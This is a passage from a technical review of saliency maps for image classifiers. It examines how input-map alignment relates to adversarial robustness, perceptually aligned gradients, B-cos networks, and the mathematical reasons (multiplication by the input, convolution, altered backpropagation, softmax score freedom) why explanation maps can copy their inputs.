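The results for individual images were much less consistent. Within a single MNIST network, images with higher alignment also tended to lie further from the decision boundary, but there was no visible correlation within the ImageNet networks. Comparing the alignments of two photographs under the same ResNet50 is therefore practically useless for predicting which would be easier to attack.

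The rise in median alignment on ImageNet is compatible with this because the formula for alignment uses an absolute value. The inner product of the image with the rescaled gradient map had a median of roughly zero, so about half the maps had a negative inner product with their image. A higher median alignment therefore means that the inner products were spread more widely around zero. This is a weaker result than the typical map coming to resemble its photograph more closely.

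Etmann and colleagues attributed the difference between the datasets to how close each network was to being linear. On ImageNet, alignment measured with the difference map made up less than 55 per cent of an upper limit on robustness in the least robust network, but almost 85 per cent in the most robust, with the constant part making up the rest. The penalty thus seemed to make the networks more like the linear example, strengthening the link between robustness and alignment as well as raising both. On MNIST, the networks were close to the linear example from the start. The constant part became important only when median robustness reached about 2.4, which is also where alignment stopped rising.

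These experiments used only one method of making networks robust, a penalty on the gradient, which acts directly on the saliency map used to compute alignment. They also included no separate measurement of interpretability or fidelity. Etmann and colleagues suggested that higher alignment might be what people had perceived as better interpretability, but warned against equating the two completely.

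One reason Etmann and colleagues gave was that black pixels have the value 0 in MNIST, so nothing in a black region can add to the inner product. But a network may rely on a region being black. For example, a gap at the top distinguishes a handwritten 4 from a 9. If three pixels have the values (1, 1, 0) and the third lies in the gap, the map (1, 1, 0) has an alignment of 1.41. A map that also marks the gap, (1, 1, −2), has an alignment of only 0.82, because the extra importance increases the map's norm without adding to the inner product. If the network does use the gap, the more informative map gets the lower score. Etmann and colleagues also noted that alignment depends on how the pixels are stored. They still expected that, for most kinds of image, higher alignment in the regions that distinguish the classes would accompany better interpretability.

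### Perceptually aligned gradients

Later research mostly studied a related property. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) examined it by changing photographs instead of looking at saliency maps. The researchers repeatedly changed a photograph's pixels in the direction that most increased the score for another class. The photograph became grainier with an ordinary network, but took on visible features of the other class with an adversarially trained one. Researchers call the gradients of such an adversarially trained network *perceptually aligned*.

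A gradient can be perceptually aligned without resembling the input. If the photograph shows a cat and the chosen class is "dog", a perceptually aligned gradient shows how to make the picture more like a dog, and may look little like the cat. A network with such gradients has learned something about what dogs look like, but we can't infer from this how similar its map for "cat" will be to the photograph.

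Kaur and colleagues wanted to know whether the effect required adversarial training. They made a ResNet-50 robust by randomised smoothing, which replaces the network's output with its average over many noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)} [f(x + \varepsilon)]$$

The network had also seen noisy images in training. The pictures again took on features of the target class. Stronger noise tended to produce one coherent object, while weaker noise produced scattered pieces. Kaur and colleagues concluded that perceptual alignment might be a general property of robust classifiers, but did not determine its cause.

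Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) point out in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that averaging gradients over noisy copies of an input, as SmoothGrad does, gives the same result as averaging the outputs and then taking the gradient. A SmoothGrad map of an ordinary network therefore estimates the gradient map of its smoothed version. The clearer picture can accurately describe the smoothed classifier, but the original network made the decision that someone wants explained.

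In networks, as in single images, the degree of perceptual alignment doesn't always match the degree of robustness. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that networks trained against only very small adversarial changes still have perceptually aligned gradients. These networks had little adversarial robustness but were about as accurate as ordinary ones.

### Whether alignment causes robustness

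Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse direction. They trained networks to have perceptually aligned gradients without showing them any adversarial images, and then measured their robustness. Their loss rewards correct classification and penalises any difference in direction between the gradient for each class $c$ and a target gradient $g(x, c)$:

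$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}(x, y) + \lambda \sum_{c} \big( 1 - \cos(\nabla_x S_c(x),\, g(x, c)) \big)$$

The ideal target gradients are unknown, so the experiments used several substitutes. The simplest was the difference $r_c - x$, where $r_c$ is an arbitrary training image of class $c$. A more elaborate one used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Such a model estimates how to change an image to make it more probable. Subtracting the general estimate from the estimate for a specific class gives the direction that makes the image more typical of that class.

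For a network called ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, the percentages of correct classifications were:

| Training | Unaltered images | Attack limited in total length | Attack limited at each pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradients towards one image per class | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| Adversarial, against attacks limited in total length | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |

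Both kinds of target made the network far more robust but considerably less accurate on unaltered images. Increasing $\lambda$ made the gradients more perceptually aligned and the network more robust. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, accuracy under attack was 66.0 per cent with the diffusion targets and 46.0 per cent with adversarial training. Ganz and colleagues described the connection between perceptually aligned gradients and robustness as bidirectional.

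This is good evidence that changing a network's gradients can make it robust, but weaker evidence about input-map similarity, because none of the targets was the input itself. The target $r_c - x$ contains the input with its sign reversed.

Training networks to concentrate their gradients on the edges in each image also significantly improved robustness on ImageNet in Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba's *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024). They added no explicit penalty on the size of the gradient. They present this as a larger gain than Ganz and colleagues' approach achieved on a reduced version of ImageNet.

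The same work shows that penalising only the size of the gradients can make a network much more robust. A Swin Transformer, a more recent design with smooth units in place of ReLUs, was trained with this penalty on unaltered images. It classified 51.6 per cent of attacked images correctly, compared with 56.1 per cent after adversarial training and none after ordinary training. The gradient maps of both robust networks strongly resembled the photographs. The training did not target this resemblance, so it was a by-product of making the network less sensitive.

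Srinivas and colleagues proposed a reason why lower sensitivity should give the maps a recognisable structure. Realistic images make up only a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, and researchers picture this part as a surface, the data manifold. A small change to a photograph can run along the surface, so that the result still looks like a photograph, or away from it, as adding static does. Split the gradient of a class score $f$ into the part along the surface and the part $\nabla^{\text{off}} f$ pointing away from it. For small random noise $u$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction,

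$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u) - f(x))^2\big] \approx \sigma^2 \|\nabla f(x)\|^2$$

If we keep only the part of the noise that points away from the surface, the same calculation gives $\sigma^2 \|\nabla^{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2$. Dividing the second result by the first gives

$$\frac{\text{response to off-manifold noise}}{\text{response to all noise}} \approx \frac{\|\nabla^{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

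The left side is a measure of how little the network responds to unrealistic changes. The right side is the share of the squared gradient that corresponds to no realistic change. The two become equal as the noise shrinks. A network that ignores unrealistic changes but still responds to realistic ones must therefore have a gradient that looks like a realistic change.

Robust training penalises sensitivity in all directions alike, but Srinivas and colleagues argue that it suppresses sensitivity to unrealistic changes first because doing so does not lower accuracy. Suppressing sensitivity to realistic changes would lower accuracy, they argue, because the model needs it to tell the classes apart. This can be proved for a linear model trained with squared error and a penalty on large weights. The model's weights are a weighted sum of the training images, $w = \sum_i a_i x_i$, and so is its gradient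 map. For deep networks, the argument is a hypothesis supported by experiments.

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robust training methods at many strengths. They compared the networks' gradients with those of a diffusion model, as a stand-in for the gradients of a perfect classifier, which aren't available. As the strength increased, the networks first became less sensitive to unrealistic changes to the input, while their response to realistic ones stayed about the same. Their gradients also came to resemble the diffusion model's more closely. Beyond a certain strength, the networks also became less sensitive to realistic changes, and both accuracy and the resemblance fell. The most robust networks therefore didn't have the most perceptually aligned gradients.

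The best possible classifier's saliency map wouldn't necessarily resemble the whole image. Srinivas and colleagues divide an image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which carries none. They prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier is zero on the distractor. If the background has nothing to do with whether a picture shows a bird, that classifier's map leaves the background out. As a partial check, they added the letter "A" to MNIST images as a distractor. The robust network was much less sensitive than the ordinary network to noise on the letter, relative to noise on the digit.

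For a linear classifier without bias, alignment and robustness are the same number, so neither causes the other. In deep networks, structured gradient maps are usually a by-product of robust training, and the best available explanation is that robust training removes sensitivity to unrealistic changes. Training the gradients directly can also remove some of that sensitivity, which is probably why Ganz and colleagues' networks became robust. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) reached a similar explanation earlier, finding that adversarial training keeps gradients closer to the surface of realistic images.

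*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses this connection to search for realistic changes to an image that would alter a classifier's decision. It uses adversarially trained ImageNet networks to identify which changes are perceptually meaningful, because their gradients follow realistic directions. This requires the gradients to be a good guide to images, but whether they also describe another classifier's decisions is a separate question.

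### B-cos networks

The best defence of input-map similarity comes from networks designed to produce it. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replace the basic operation of a neural network with one that rewards resemblance between weights and input. A conventional unit computes the inner product of its weights $w$ and its input $x$, which equals $\|w\| \, \|x\| \cos(x, w)$. A B-cos unit rescales the weights to length 1 (written $\hat w$) and raises the cosine to a power $B$, keeping its sign:

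$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \|x\| \, |\cos(x, \hat w)|^B \, \text{sgn}(\cos(x, \hat w))$$

The output can't exceed $\|x\|$, and it reaches this limit only if the weights point in the same direction as the input. For example, the input (3, 4) has length 5. With $B = 2$, a unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 1 with this input and outputs 5. A unit with weights (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 and outputs $5 \times 0.36 = 1.8$, whereas a conventional unit with the same weights would output 3. A larger $B$ further reduces the outputs of units whose weights align poorly with the input.

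Training rewards a high score for the correct class. In a network made of these units, the score can approach its limit only if the units in every layer match their inputs, so the weights come to match patterns typical of the class.

To produce a map, we rewrite each unit as a weighted sum whose weights depend on the input:

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \tilde w(x)^T x, \qquad \tilde w(x) = |\cos(x, \hat w)|^{B-1} \, \hat w$$

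For the unit with the weights (1, 0), $\tilde w(x)$ is (0.6, 0), and its inner product with (3, 4) is again 1.8. A whole layer becomes a matrix in the same way. Multiplying the matrices of all $L$ layers gives a single matrix for the network:

$$f(x) = W_{1 \to L}(x) \, x$$

Multiplying the row for a class by the input, feature by feature, shows how much each pixel contributes to the score, and the contributions add up to the score exactly. Böhle and colleagues also display the rows themselves as colour pictures, which look like the objects in the photographs.

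To let black pixels contribute to the score, they give each pixel six values: red, green, blue, and one minus each of these. A black pixel therefore has three values equal to one. For the colour pictures, they leave out pixels that don't contribute positively, which makes the object stand out more.

B-cos networks performed nearly as well as conventional ones. On ImageNet, a B-cos DenseNet-121 classified 73.3 per cent of images correctly, against 74.4 per cent for the original, and longer training eliminated the difference. The B-cos units, which were not optimised, made training and use up to 60 per cent slower.

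Böhle and colleagues tested the maps on grids of nine images from different classes. For each class in the grid, they measured how much of the map's positive importance fell on the image of that class. The maps built from $W_{1 \to L}(x)$ scored nearly perfectly and higher than gradient maps, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and other common methods applied to the same networks. Those other methods also scored lower than the $W_{1 \to L}(x)$ maps when applied to conventional networks.

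### Which feature secures the fidelity

B-cos networks produce maps that resemble the input and add up to the score, but the second property doesn't depend on the first. The maps add up to the score because every layer can be written as a matrix that depends on the input, with no constant term, a property called *dynamic linearity*. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) makes the same distinction, attributing the complete sum to the network's lack of a bias term. The preference for weights that match the input also makes the maps easier to interpret and helps them locate the relevant features.

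Böhle and colleagues observe that ReLU networks also have an accurate linear summary for every input, but that people generally can't read it. If the network has biases, the summary includes a constant. Without biases, the gradient × input map adds up to the score, by Euler's theorem, even if the map looks like noise.

In their experiment on CIFAR-10, they trained the same network with values of $B$ from 1 to 2.5. At $B = 1$ the units have no extra preference for weights that match the input, but the linear summary $f(x) = W_{1 \to L}(x) \, x$ is just as exact as at 2.5. As $B$ increased, the maps became clearer and the scores on the image grids rose significantly, while accuracy fell from 93.5 per cent at $B = 1$ to 92.4 at 2.5. Since the summary was exact throughout, the maps must have improved because the networks with higher $B$ relied on patterns that were easier to recognise and locate.

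A map can also add up to the score without being completely faithful to the model. For the earlier unit with weights (1, 0), $B = 2$ and input (3, 4), the linear summary (0.6, 0) gives the second pixel no contribution. But increasing the second pixel turns the input away from the weights and lowers the output. The true gradient is (0.98, −0.29), and its inner product with the input is 1.8, the same as the summary's. Both maps therefore account for the whole output, but only the gradient shows that the second pixel matters. They differ because the B-cos summary holds the factor $|\cos(x, \hat w)|^{B-1}$ fixed, although it depends on both pixels.

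*SIC* (2025), which introduces an interpretable image classifier, argues on this basis that B-cos explanations are faithful. It treats $W_{1 \to L}(x)$ as fixed when explaining a single input, although the matrix differs between inputs. Under that assumption, the contributions satisfy a standard list of requirements for explanations. The assumption may be acceptable for explaining how the network combined the pixels it received, but finding out what would happen if a pixel changed requires the gradient or a direct test.

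The preference for matching weights does make resemblance informative in B-cos networks. When $B$ is large, a strong output means that the weights closely match the input, so the map shows which learned pattern the network found. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the method to graph data, makes this argument and notes that a ReLU network can be rewritten in the same linear form, but its weights generally can't be read as a measure of how well a pattern matches. Resemblance therefore wouldn't have the same meaning in a network built differently.

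*B-cos LM* (2025) extends the method to text, where a map can't visually resemble its input. It converts pre-trained language models into B-cos models and attributes their outputs to individual input features. The completeness of these explanations again depends on the layers being dynamically linear and having no bias terms.

### Exact maps with low alignment

The linear classifier provides the clearest evidence that alignment and robustness can be the same thing, and it also shows why neither can measure fidelity. Its gradient map is exact whatever the weights are, but the map's alignment varies with the weights. For the image (3, 4), classifiers with weights (3, 4), (1, 0) and (2, −1) have alignments of 5, 3 and 0.89. These values measure how far the image would have to move to change each classifier's decision.

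We can also hold the classifier fixed and change the map. The classifier with weights (1, 0) uses only the first pixel, and its gradient map correctly gives the second pixel an importance of 0. If we replace this map with a copy of the image, (3, 4), the same formula gives 5, the highest value possible for this image, instead of 3. Yet the copy marks the second pixel as more important than the first, although the classifier ignores the second pixel.

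## Mathematical reasons why a map can copy the input

The mathematics of several standard saliency methods can produce a map that is close to a copy of the input. The resemblance can come from multiplying the gradient by the input, from convolution, from modified backpropagation rules, or from a freedom in how a network sets its class scores. These cases have different implications for fidelity, because a map can resemble its input and still be an exact gradient.

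### Multiplication by the input

Suppose a model with two features computes $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$. For the input (3, 2), the gradient map is (1, −1), which describes the model exactly but has a cosine of only 0.20 with the input. Gradient × input gives (3, −2), with a cosine of 0.38. Many heat maps show only the absolute value of each importance, which turns the gradient × input map into (3, 2), a copy of the input with a cosine of 1.

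The same happens with any combination of signs in the weights:

| Weights, and so gradient map | Score | Cosine with input | Gradient × input | Cosine with input | Absolute values of the product | Cosine with input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 5 | 0.98 | (3, 2) | 1 | (3, 2) | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0.20 | (3, −2) | 0.38 | (3, 2) | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −0.20 | (−3, 2) | −0.38 | (3, 2) | 1 |
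| (−1, −1) | −5 | −0.98 | (−3, −2) | −1 | (3, 2) | 1 |

The models with weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) give opposite scores for every input, but their absolute maps are identical.

The copy is perfect only because the two weights are equal in size. For $f(x) = x_1 - 5x_2$, the absolute product is (3, 10), and its cosine with the input is 0.77. In a large image, however, even very unequal weights leave much of the picture visible. Suppose that the weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and that no pixel value is negative. Then

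$$\cos(x, |x \odot w|) = \frac{\sum_i x_i^2 |w_i|}{\|x\| \sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2 w_i^2}} \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}|w|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.80$$

If a linear classifier has learned nothing and its weights are random Gaussian values, multiplying the absolute weights by the image gives a map whose cosine similarity to the image is about 0.80. This holds for almost any image because the image cancels out of the formula. Pearson correlation can also be high for such a classifier. If a fifth of the pixels are white and the rest are black, the correlation between the absolute weights and the image is about 0, but it rises to 0.76 when the weights are multiplied by the image.

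Adebayo and colleagues kept an input fixed, drew two random vectors from a truncated normal or a uniform distribution, and multiplied the input by each of them in place of a gradient. The structure of the input dominated the products, especially if the input was sparse, with mostly zero values. In an image of a handwritten digit on a black background, for example, the black pixels stay at zero. This helps explain why the outline of an object can survive in maps that multiply the input by a gradient, even after much of the network is randomised.

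The problem extends to other methods that multiply by the input. Adebayo and colleagues list integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) among the methods that approximate gradient × input in ReLU networks. DeepLIFT compares each unit's output with its output for a reference input, and LRP passes the class score back through the network, dividing it among the units in each layer. Adebayo and colleagues also note that for a random linear model, the gradient map is white noise, while integrated gradients returns a noisy version of the input image.

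Their formula for integrated gradients on a linear model contains a slip, an extra factor of ½. The gradient of a linear model is $w$ at every point on the path from the baseline $\bar{x}$ to the input, so its average is also $w$:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 w \, d\alpha = (x - \bar{x}) \odot w$$

With a baseline of (0, 0), the two-feature example gives importances of (3, −2). They add up to 1, the difference between the scores at the input and at the baseline, whereas the halved importances would add up to ½. The mistaken halving doesn't affect the argument, because it leaves the pattern of importances unchanged.

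A defender of these methods can reply that the product correctly explains a linear model. The first feature adds 3 to the score and the second subtracts 2, and a large input value does contribute more than a small one with a weight of the same size. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) defines the relevance of a linear model's inputs as this product. On this view, some resemblance to the input is part of a correct explanation.

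The reply is sound for the signed product, but the contributions are relative to a zero point. If a program subtracts 2.5 from both features before the model receives them, the input becomes (0.5, −0.5). The model still computes a score of 1, because the constant cancels in $x_1 - x_2$. But gradient × input changes from (3, −2) to (0.5, 0.5), so the second feature now counts in favour of the score instead of against it. Both maps correctly show how much each feature contributes compared with zero, but zero in the second map corresponds to 2.5 in the original features. The reply also doesn't support a heat map of absolute values, because that discards the signs, which are the only difference between the four models in the table.

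### Convolution

Edges can appear in a saliency map even without multiplication by the input. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes one output at each position. Adebayo and colleagues analysed about the simplest network of this kind, with a single 3 × 3 filter $w$, a ReLU at each position, and a score that adds up all the ReLU outputs:

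$$S(x) = \sum_{i,j} \max\big(0, (w * x)_{ij}\big), \qquad (w * x)_{ij} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{l=-1}^{1} w_{kl} \, x_{i-k,\,j-l}$$

Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the ReLU at position $(i, j)$ is active and 0 if it isn't. Away from the border, each pixel feeds into nine ReLUs, once through each weight of the filter. An active ReLU passes that weight on to the derivative and an inactive one contributes nothing, so

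$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l} \, w_{kl}$$

The pixel values affect the right-hand side only by determining which of the nine ReLUs are active. Nine ReLUs have $2^9 = 512$ possible activity patterns, so for a given filter the derivative can take at most 512 values.

In a uniform region of brightness $b$, the filter gives the same result at every position, $b$ times the sum of its weights. The nine ReLUs are therefore either all active or all inactive, and the gradient is the same throughout the region. At the border between a dark and a bright region, which ReLUs are active can change, and the gradient changes with it.

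A strip of eight pixels shows the effect. Suppose the filter computes twice the left neighbour, plus the pixel itself, minus twice the right neighbour, and the strip continues in the same way at both ends:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter output | 1 | 1 | 1 | −7 | −3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| ReLU active | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
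| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient is 1 in both uniform regions, although one is five times as bright as the other, and it differs from 1 only around the edge. It would not change if the bright side had a brightness of 50. The map therefore looks more like a line drawing of the input than a copy of it.

The filter detects edges without having been trained to. Adebayo and colleagues found that gradient maps, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation behaved like edge detectors on a network of this type with random weights. They attributed this to the convolutional structure.

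One filter doesn't find every edge, though. If we reverse the strip so that brightness falls from 5 to 1, all eight ReLUs are active, so the gradient is 1 everywhere and the edge disappears from the map. A network with many different filters is more likely to have at least one that responds to any given edge.

The gradient in this example is perfectly faithful to the network. Brightening pixel 6 slightly raises the score three times as much as brightening pixel 1 by the same amount. An edge in the map therefore doesn't show that the method has failed or that the network has learned to recognise anything. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that such a map may still contain information about the network's architecture, which is useful only if the question can be answered from the architecture alone.

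The derivation covers a single layer whose outputs all contribute positively to the score. Adebayo and colleagues say only that a similar principle may apply to stacked layers. If a further layer combines the outputs with random positive and negative weights, the edges largely cancel out of the true gradient. They can reappear if a saliency method discards negative signals during backpropagation.

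### Altered rules of backpropagation

DeconvNet and guided backpropagation both remove negative signals at each ReLU. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes how DeconvNet runs a network's layers in reverse to show which patterns in an image activated a unit. Many networks contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small region. DeconvNet records where each of these values came from, and uses these records, called switches, to return the signal to the same positions on the reverse pass. This preserves the structure of the original image.

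Simonyan and colleagues showed that DeconvNet is equivalent to computing the gradient except at the ReLUs. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), which introduced guided backpropagation, says that this method and DeconvNet both compute an "imputed" version of the gradient, not the true one. Both are meant to visualise what activates a unit, and a clear picture of that isn't necessarily a derivative of the class score.

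Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, tested which part of the backward pass produces the clear pictures. They built eight versions by combining four treatments of the ReLUs with two treatments of max-pooling. Object edges appeared only in versions that removed negative backward signals. The max-pooling switches made the pictures slightly clearer, but the edges were still recognisable without them.

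They then recorded the switches and the pattern of active ReLUs for an image, and changed only the unit the map was supposed to explain. They used the most active unit, a random other unit, and a random positive mixture of all units. The three maps barely differed, especially for units deep in the network. The recorded information about the image influenced the maps much more than the choice of unit did.

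This information describes the image in considerable detail. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained a second network to reconstruct images from the first network's output and some of the records. With both the switches and the ReLU patterns, the error was 15 per cent lower than with the switches alone and 46 per cent lower than with the ReLU patterns alone. They compare the records to phase in a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into waves. If we randomise the strength of every wave but keep its phase, which fixes its position, the edges of the image are still visible. Similarly, the records contain the location of features but not the strength of the network's response to them.

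#### Why guided backpropagation recovers the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out the effect for a network with random weights. The network has one convolutional layer with $N$ filters $w^{(i)}$, followed by ReLUs and a final layer that sums their outputs, weighted by $V_{ij}$, to give a class score. All weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$.

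Write $y^{(j)}$ for the $j$-th patch of the image, and $D_j^T$ for the operation that puts a patch back in its place. Up to an overall scale, the map is

$$E(x) = \sum_j D_j^T \sum_{i=1}^N h(V_{ij}) \, w^{(i)} \, \mathbf{1}\big[\langle w^{(i)}, y^{(j)} \rangle > 0\big]$$

For the gradient map, $h(V) = V$. For guided backpropagation, $h(V) = \max(V, 0)$, which removes the negative signals. With many filters, the inner sum is close to $N$ times its average, and the average is the product of two simpler ones:

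$$\mathbb{E}[\max(V, 0)] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[w \, \mathbf{1}[\langle w, y \rangle > 0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

The second average points in the direction of the patch $y$ because it includes only filters that respond positively to the patch. Each of these filters has an equally likely mirror image across the line through $y$, which responds equally strongly. Adding the two cancels their components perpendicular to the line and leaves a vector along $y$. A random layer therefore gives back the patch it received, and putting all the patches in place gives back the image.

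For the gradient map, the average of $V$ is 0 instead of $c / \sqrt{2\pi}$, so the copies of the patch cancel and the map is approximately noise. The noise is accurate, because this network's response to the image is random. Guided backpropagation produces a recognisable picture, but the picture contains no information about the class score, because the random weights $V_{ij}$ affect it only through their average.

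The same calculation explains why edges appeared in the true gradient of the one-layer network. Its ReLU outputs all have a weight of 1, so nothing cancels. With many random filters instead of one, even its true gradient would approximate the recovered image.

The proof assumes that every patch has the same length $\|y\|$, which photographs don't satisfy. Without this assumption, guided backpropagation rescales each patch to length 1 before adding them up. For the earlier strip, (1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5), and patches of three pixels, the result is proportional to

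$$(1.73,\ 1.73,\ 1.35,\ 0.91,\ 2.24,\ 1.85,\ 1.73,\ 1.73)$$

The map has equal values in the dark and bright regions and differs only at the edge. Guided backpropagation therefore recovers local structure but not brightness. The map's similarity to the input would be higher on a measure that compares edges than on one that compares pixel values.

The recovery also depends on small filters. Nie and colleagues estimate that the number of filters needed grows with the number of weights in each. For a 3 × 3 filter on a colour image, about a thousand are enough to keep the error below 0.1. If every unit takes the whole image as input, the number needed is unrealistically large. In their test on a photograph of a tabby cat, guided backpropagation with 256 random filters produced a recognisable cat, while the gradient map and DeconvNet produced noise. Without convolution, all three methods produced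 noise. Even with a smaller image and 70,000 hidden units, guided backpropagation gave a worse picture on a network without convolution than on a convolutional network with 64 filters. Adding max-pooling to the convolutional network made the cat appear in the DeconvNet map too.

#### Trained networks

The proof doesn't apply directly to trained networks, because their weights aren't independent random numbers. Nie and colleagues argue that trained filters cover only some kinds of patch. Filters in the first layer typically respond to edges, so they remove patches without edges, and later layers remove further patterns. The map therefore recovers only part of the image, often without the background. According to Nie and colleagues, this filtering is nearly the same for every class, although a viewer could take the missing background as evidence that the network relied mainly on the object.

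They supported this with several experiments on VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. For 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they computed maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between the maps. The distance was much larger for gradient maps than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same.

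Mahendran and Vedaldi had seen little change between units even in gradient maps, which seems to contradict Nie and colleagues' finding. But Mahendran and Vedaldi judged the maps by eye, whereas Nie and colleagues measured the distance pixel by pixel, and two speckled maps can look alike while differing at most pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi also found that clearer maps weren't better at locating objects. They used each map as a starting point for separating the object from its background in 4,276 images. With the network AlexNet, the overlap with the correct outline was 57.1 per cent for gradient maps and 55.6 per cent for their equivalent of guided backpropagation. DeconvNet reached 48.3 per cent, barely more than the 46.3 per cent for a blurry spot that was the same for every image.

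#### Products of positive matrices

Sixt and colleagues examined a related problem in several versions of LRP. One common version passes relevance back only along positive contributions. If unit $i$ receives $w_{ij} h_j$ from unit $j$ in the layer below, unit $j$ gets the share

$$\frac{\max(0,\, w_{ij} h_j)}{\sum_k \max(0,\, w_{ik} h_k)}$$

of the relevance of unit $i$. The shares for a whole layer form a matrix with no negative entries, and the map is the product of all these matrices, applied to a vector that selects the class:

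$$E(x) = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+ \, v_{\text{class}}$$

Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, such a product approaches a rank-1 matrix as the number of layers grows. A rank-1 matrix turns every vector into a multiple of one fixed vector, so the choice of class then affects only the overall scale of the map, and rescaling the map for display removes that difference.

For a small example, let every layer have two units, each of which passes two-thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below and one-third to the other. Start with all the relevance on the first unit for class A, and on the second for class B:

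| Layers passed | Map for class A | Map for class B | Cosine between the maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.667) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.444, 0.556) | 0.98 |
| 5 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) | 0.99997 |

After five layers, the map is practically the same for both classes. Negative entries can prevent this by allowing relevance to cancel, but a version of LRP that gives positive contributions twice the weight of negative ones still converged in experiments.

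In tests of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 200 photographs, the relevance at the final layer was replaced with two random vectors, and both were passed back through the network. For nearly all the altered backpropagation methods, including guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, the two results converged to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and the version of LRP that is equivalent to gradient × input. In a separate comparison, the converging methods produced almost identical maps for the correct class and a random one, with an SSIM very close to 1. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

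The theorem explains why a map can ignore the last layers, but it doesn't imply that the map must resemble the input. The resemblance arises because the map then depends mostly on the early layers, which respond to edges and other local features. The altered methods tend to highlight contours, but the network may rely on other features. Sixt and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that image classifiers often rely more on texture than on shape. For instance, a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant was classified as an elephant.

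Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may matter less in some applications. In brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, for example, local features are themselves evidence of the disease, and the scans don't contain conflicting evidence for another class.

### Freedom in the class scores

A gradient map can copy the input even if nobody multiplies it by the input or alters backpropagation. Most classifiers convert class scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

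$$p_i(x) = \frac{\exp(S_i(x))}{\sum_j \exp(S_j(x))}$$

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that adding any function $g(x)$ to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the factor $\exp(g(x))$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. However, the gradient of each score changes by $\nabla g(x)$.

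To copy the input into the map, choose $g(x) = c\|x\|^2 / 2$, whose gradient is $cx$. Suppose that class A has the score $x_1 - x_2$ from the two-feature example and class B always has the score 0. For the input (3, 2) and $c = 10$:

| | Original scores | Scores with $g$ added |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for A and B | 1 and 0 | 66 and 65 |
| Probability of A | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gradient map for A | (1, −1) | (31, 19) |
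| Cosine with the input | 0.20 | 0.999 |
| Alignment | 0.71 | 3.60 |
| Distance to the nearest input classified differently | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Gradient of the difference between the scores | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

The model makes the same decisions with the same confidence, but its gradient map is now almost a perfect copy of the input. Alignment has increased fivefold, although adversarial robustness hasn't changed. The gradient for class B was originally zero, but its map is now an exact copy of the input, (30, 20).

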